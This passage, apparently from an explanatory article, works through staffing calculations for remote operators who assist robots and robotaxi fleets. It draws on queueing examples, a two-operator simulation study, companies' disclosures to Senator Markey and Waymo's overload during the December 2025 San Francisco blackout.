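| Cognitive time, in larger teams of the same robots | More robots to monitor |
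| Cognitive time, with more autonomous robots in a team of the same size | Harder problems or older knowledge |
| Neither, but operators choose worse robots or commands | Thinking that operators have cut short |

The designer can separate the effect of harder problems from that of older knowledge by giving operators the same fault after a short and a long absence. If the longer absence makes no difference, the harder problems are the more likely cause.

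The most direct test is to remove system time and cognitive time in turn and see how many robots the operator can then keep working. In a simulator, every feed can load instantly and an assistant can enter the commands, which removes most of the system time. To reduce cognitive time, the simulator can use its record of every fault to select the right robot and display a sentence such as "A shelf has blocked aisle 7, and the far end is still unsearched". The operator then spends a few seconds reading instead of choosing a robot and working out its situation, but still has to plan.

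In the illustration with growing cognitive time, the operator spends six seconds of each visit planning and the rest of the thinking time choosing and understanding. If reading the sentence takes three seconds, fan-out with the original robots is 8.4 with the sentence and 8 with perfect equipment, so the two improvements help about equally. With the improved robots, the sentence raises fan-out from 28.6 to 74.7, while perfect equipment raises it only to 32.5. A real system won't have a perfect diagnosis to display, but a difference this large would justify working on a diagnosis display before buying a faster link.

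## Staffing a fleet with a pool of operators

The warehouse operator always looks after the same six robots. In a large fleet, requests can go to whichever operator is free, so the question becomes how many operators the whole fleet needs:

operators needed = robots × requests per robot-hour × handling time in hours / target utilization

Handling time runs from when an operator accepts a request until that operator is free again. It excludes the time the robot waits for someone to accept.

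Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. That makes 30,000 seconds of work, or 8.3 operator-hours, every hour. If operators should be busy 70 percent of the time, the fleet needs 8.3 / 0.7, or about 12 operators.

Each vehicle's attention demand is 30 seconds in every 3,600, so one operator who never paused could serve 120 vehicles. With 12 operators, each has only 83 vehicles, which leaves some slack.

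A pool makes better use of slack than separate operators do. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely, standard queueing theory gives these average waits for the 1,000 vehicles:

| Arrangement | Operators busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 operators, each with their own vehicles | 69% | over a minute |
| Pool of 12 | 69% | 1.4 s |
| Pool of 10 | 83% | 9 s |
| Pool of 9 | 93% | 34 s |

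In a pool, a vehicle waits only if all the operators are busy at once, so 10 operators might be enough to keep waits short. But the 70 percent limit is about how well people work when they are busy, and a busy shift is tiring even when few vehicles are waiting.

Keeping 12 operators on duty day and night requires a staff of about 58, if each person works five shifts a week with just under seven hours of active work per shift.

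### What changes the number

In this example, each second of handling time requires 0.4 of an operator, whether the operator spends it waiting or thinking. If 10 of the 30 seconds are system time and 20 are cognitive time, halving the system time reduces the pool from 12 operators to 10. Halving the cognitive time instead reduces it from 12 to 8.

A pool also removes one reason cognitive time might grow. The operator doesn't monitor the fleet or choose a vehicle, so a request need not take longer with 10,000 vehicles than with 1,000. Harder problems can still take longer. If better vehicles send half as many requests but each takes twice as long, the fleet needs as many operators as before.

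The disadvantage of a pool is that the operator who takes a call has probably never seen the vehicle before. If catching up adds 10 seconds to each call, the pool grows from 12 operators to 16. But an operator assigned 83 vehicles, each calling once an hour, would hardly remember them either. Remembering a vehicle helps most when it calls again within a few minutes, so the software could send a repeat call to the same operator if that person is free, and otherwise give the next operator a short note.

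Requests that arrive together are a bigger problem, and average demand over a month doesn't reveal it. Suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic lights in one district, and 200 of the vehicles now need an answer after every five minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the fleet would send 3,200 requests an hour and would need about 38 operators. The 12 on duty can answer only 1,440 an hour. Once a backlog builds up, a vehicle waits about ten minutes for each answer, and so do the 800 vehicles outside the district if they share the queue.

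### Two operators sharing the same robots

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested what a second operator adds. They had 48 people search a simulated site for explosives, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six robots that sniffed for bombs inside five buildings, and the others had those six and eight more that swept for mines outdoors. Partners saw the same screen, could command any robot and could message each other.

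| After 20 minutes | Alone | In a pair, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found with six robots | 5 | 3.56 |
| Robots in use, out of six | 3.47 | 2.19 |
| Mines found with 14 robots | 28 | 15.25 |

A pair found about seven bombs and one person found five, but the difference per person was not significant. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to task saturation, in which extra robots add little because there are only five buildings to search. With mines, two people found hardly more than one person did. Most of the mines lay near the entrances, and once those were gone, the rest were harder to find and mattered less. Whetten and colleagues call this task diffusion.

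The second person did free up attention. In the larger task, members of pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27 percent less time pressure. The answers didn't affect anyone's score, so they are only a rough measure of spare capacity.

Pairs who divided the mine-sweeping robots more unequally also found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89, but there was no such relationship for bombs. Specialists may simply be more efficient, but with so few pairs the correlation could also reflect one keen partner who took over the job. Splitting the pool of 12 operators into two specialized groups of six, each with half the requests, raises the average wait from 1.4 to 5.4 seconds. Specialization is still worthwhile if specialists are more than about four seconds faster per request.

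Whetten and colleagues then found in simulation that a team performed best when its operator used only half of their capacity. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after a 20 percent penalty for communication. Spare time helps because the operator can return to a robot before its performance drops to the threshold.

That gain depends on robots getting steadily worse while nobody attends to them, and Whetten and colleagues caution that the best amount of slack depends on their assumptions. If a vehicle drives normally until it sends a request, the operator has nothing to improve between requests. Spare capacity in a request pool mainly shortens the queue, so the 50 percent figure is a poor staffing target.

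### What robotaxi companies disclose

The best public evidence on pools comes from driverless cars and trucks. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, none would say how often these people intervene. Without this request rate, nobody outside the companies can use the staffing formula.

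The replies describe what the remote staff may do. At Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, they can only give information or advice, and a truck that gets no answer is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. According to the replies, Tesla gives its remote staff the most control.

| Company | What remote staff can do | What the company disclosed about the workload |
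|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | 12-hour shifts, but no staff numbers |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposal or suggest another | A "relatively small number" of staff |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of interactions in 2022 to 6% |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No staff numbers |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Staff watch a queue of requests |
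| Waymo | Advise | About 70 people on duty for over 3,000 vehicles, with answers in "a matter of seconds" |
| Zoox | Advise | Cuts the number of available robotaxis or adds staff when utilization requires it |

The companies made all these measurements themselves. Motional's figure shows that better driving software changes the kind of problem that reaches a person. Because the figure is a share, it doesn't show whether the total number of requests fell or whether the remaining ones take longer. Zoox applies the staffing formula in practice. If utilization gets too high, the company can reduce the number of robots or add operators.

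Waymo's figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 people on duty work out at about 43 vehicles per person. This ratio is not a measured fan-out, so it is not directly comparable with the 12 to 16 robots per operator at the top of the range that Whetten and colleagues cite from earlier work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the staff respond only to requests and don't monitor vehicles continuously. The 70 people include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, but not the people who support riders or collect stranded cars. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, some of which is presumably parked or charging at any time.

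The ratio is also consistent with very different workloads. If all 3,000 vehicles were on the road, each would take up 59 seconds of staff time per hour if the staff were busy 70 percent of the time, but only 17 seconds if they were busy 20 percent of the time. Waymo treats request rates and exact staffing ratios as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer.

"A matter of seconds" is the average time from request to answer, including the delay on the link and the person's thinking time. The average covers easy requests, such as checking whether a car is clean, as well as requests to suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo also says in its letter that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of its questions before a person answers. That keeps the car moving, but the operator may already have spent time on the question, and a staffing estimate has to include that time.

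Markey's report criticizes delays in the link, particularly for the half of Waymo's remote staff who work in the Philippines. Their median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. In the invented fleet, the extra 0.2 seconds per round trip raises the number of operators needed by less than 0.1. The same delay could matter much more to someone steering the car. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

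Wrong advice is a more serious concern than slow advice. According to the report, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A person who only advises can therefore still cause a driving error, although all seven companies say that their vehicles would reject unsafe guidance. A company that hurries its staff to shorten handling time may need fewer operators but get more of these errors.

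### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and overloaded Waymo's remote staff. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed, and wait at the junction until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

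In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion as well as by dark signals or slow answers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops.

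The delays also affected emergency services and public transit. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls took just over two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. SFMTA thinks the city's records understate the problem because staff were too busy with the emergency to write everything down.

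At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests had delayed both the hotline and remote assistance, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In such an emergency, a car that waits too long for an answer blocks the road, and the police or fire service then phones the company about it, so one unanswered request can create a second job for the staff.

Stopped cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent. An operator who answers requests in order of arrival could spend 30 seconds on a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting for help. During a jam, operators need a map of the stopped cars as well as a queue of requests.

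Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". But the software determined how often the cars asked for help, so the distinction is not clear-cut. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule in its early deployment, when the fleet was much smaller. A rule that adds almost no work with 50 cars can overwhelm the staff with 800 if all the cars request the same confirmation at once.

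Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that the cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing, its representatives mentioned better staffing for emergencies but couldn't say how many people they had added. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent that evening, how many staff answered them or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't check whether the changes would be enough.

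In the hypothetical fleet, marking the region would help far more than calling in a few extra operators. If it let the 200 affected vehicles resolve nine out of ten of their requests without an operator, the fleet would send 1,040 requests an hour instead of 3,200 and need 12 or 13 operators instead of 38. The hotline would still need its own staff, because a 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to ensure that emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.
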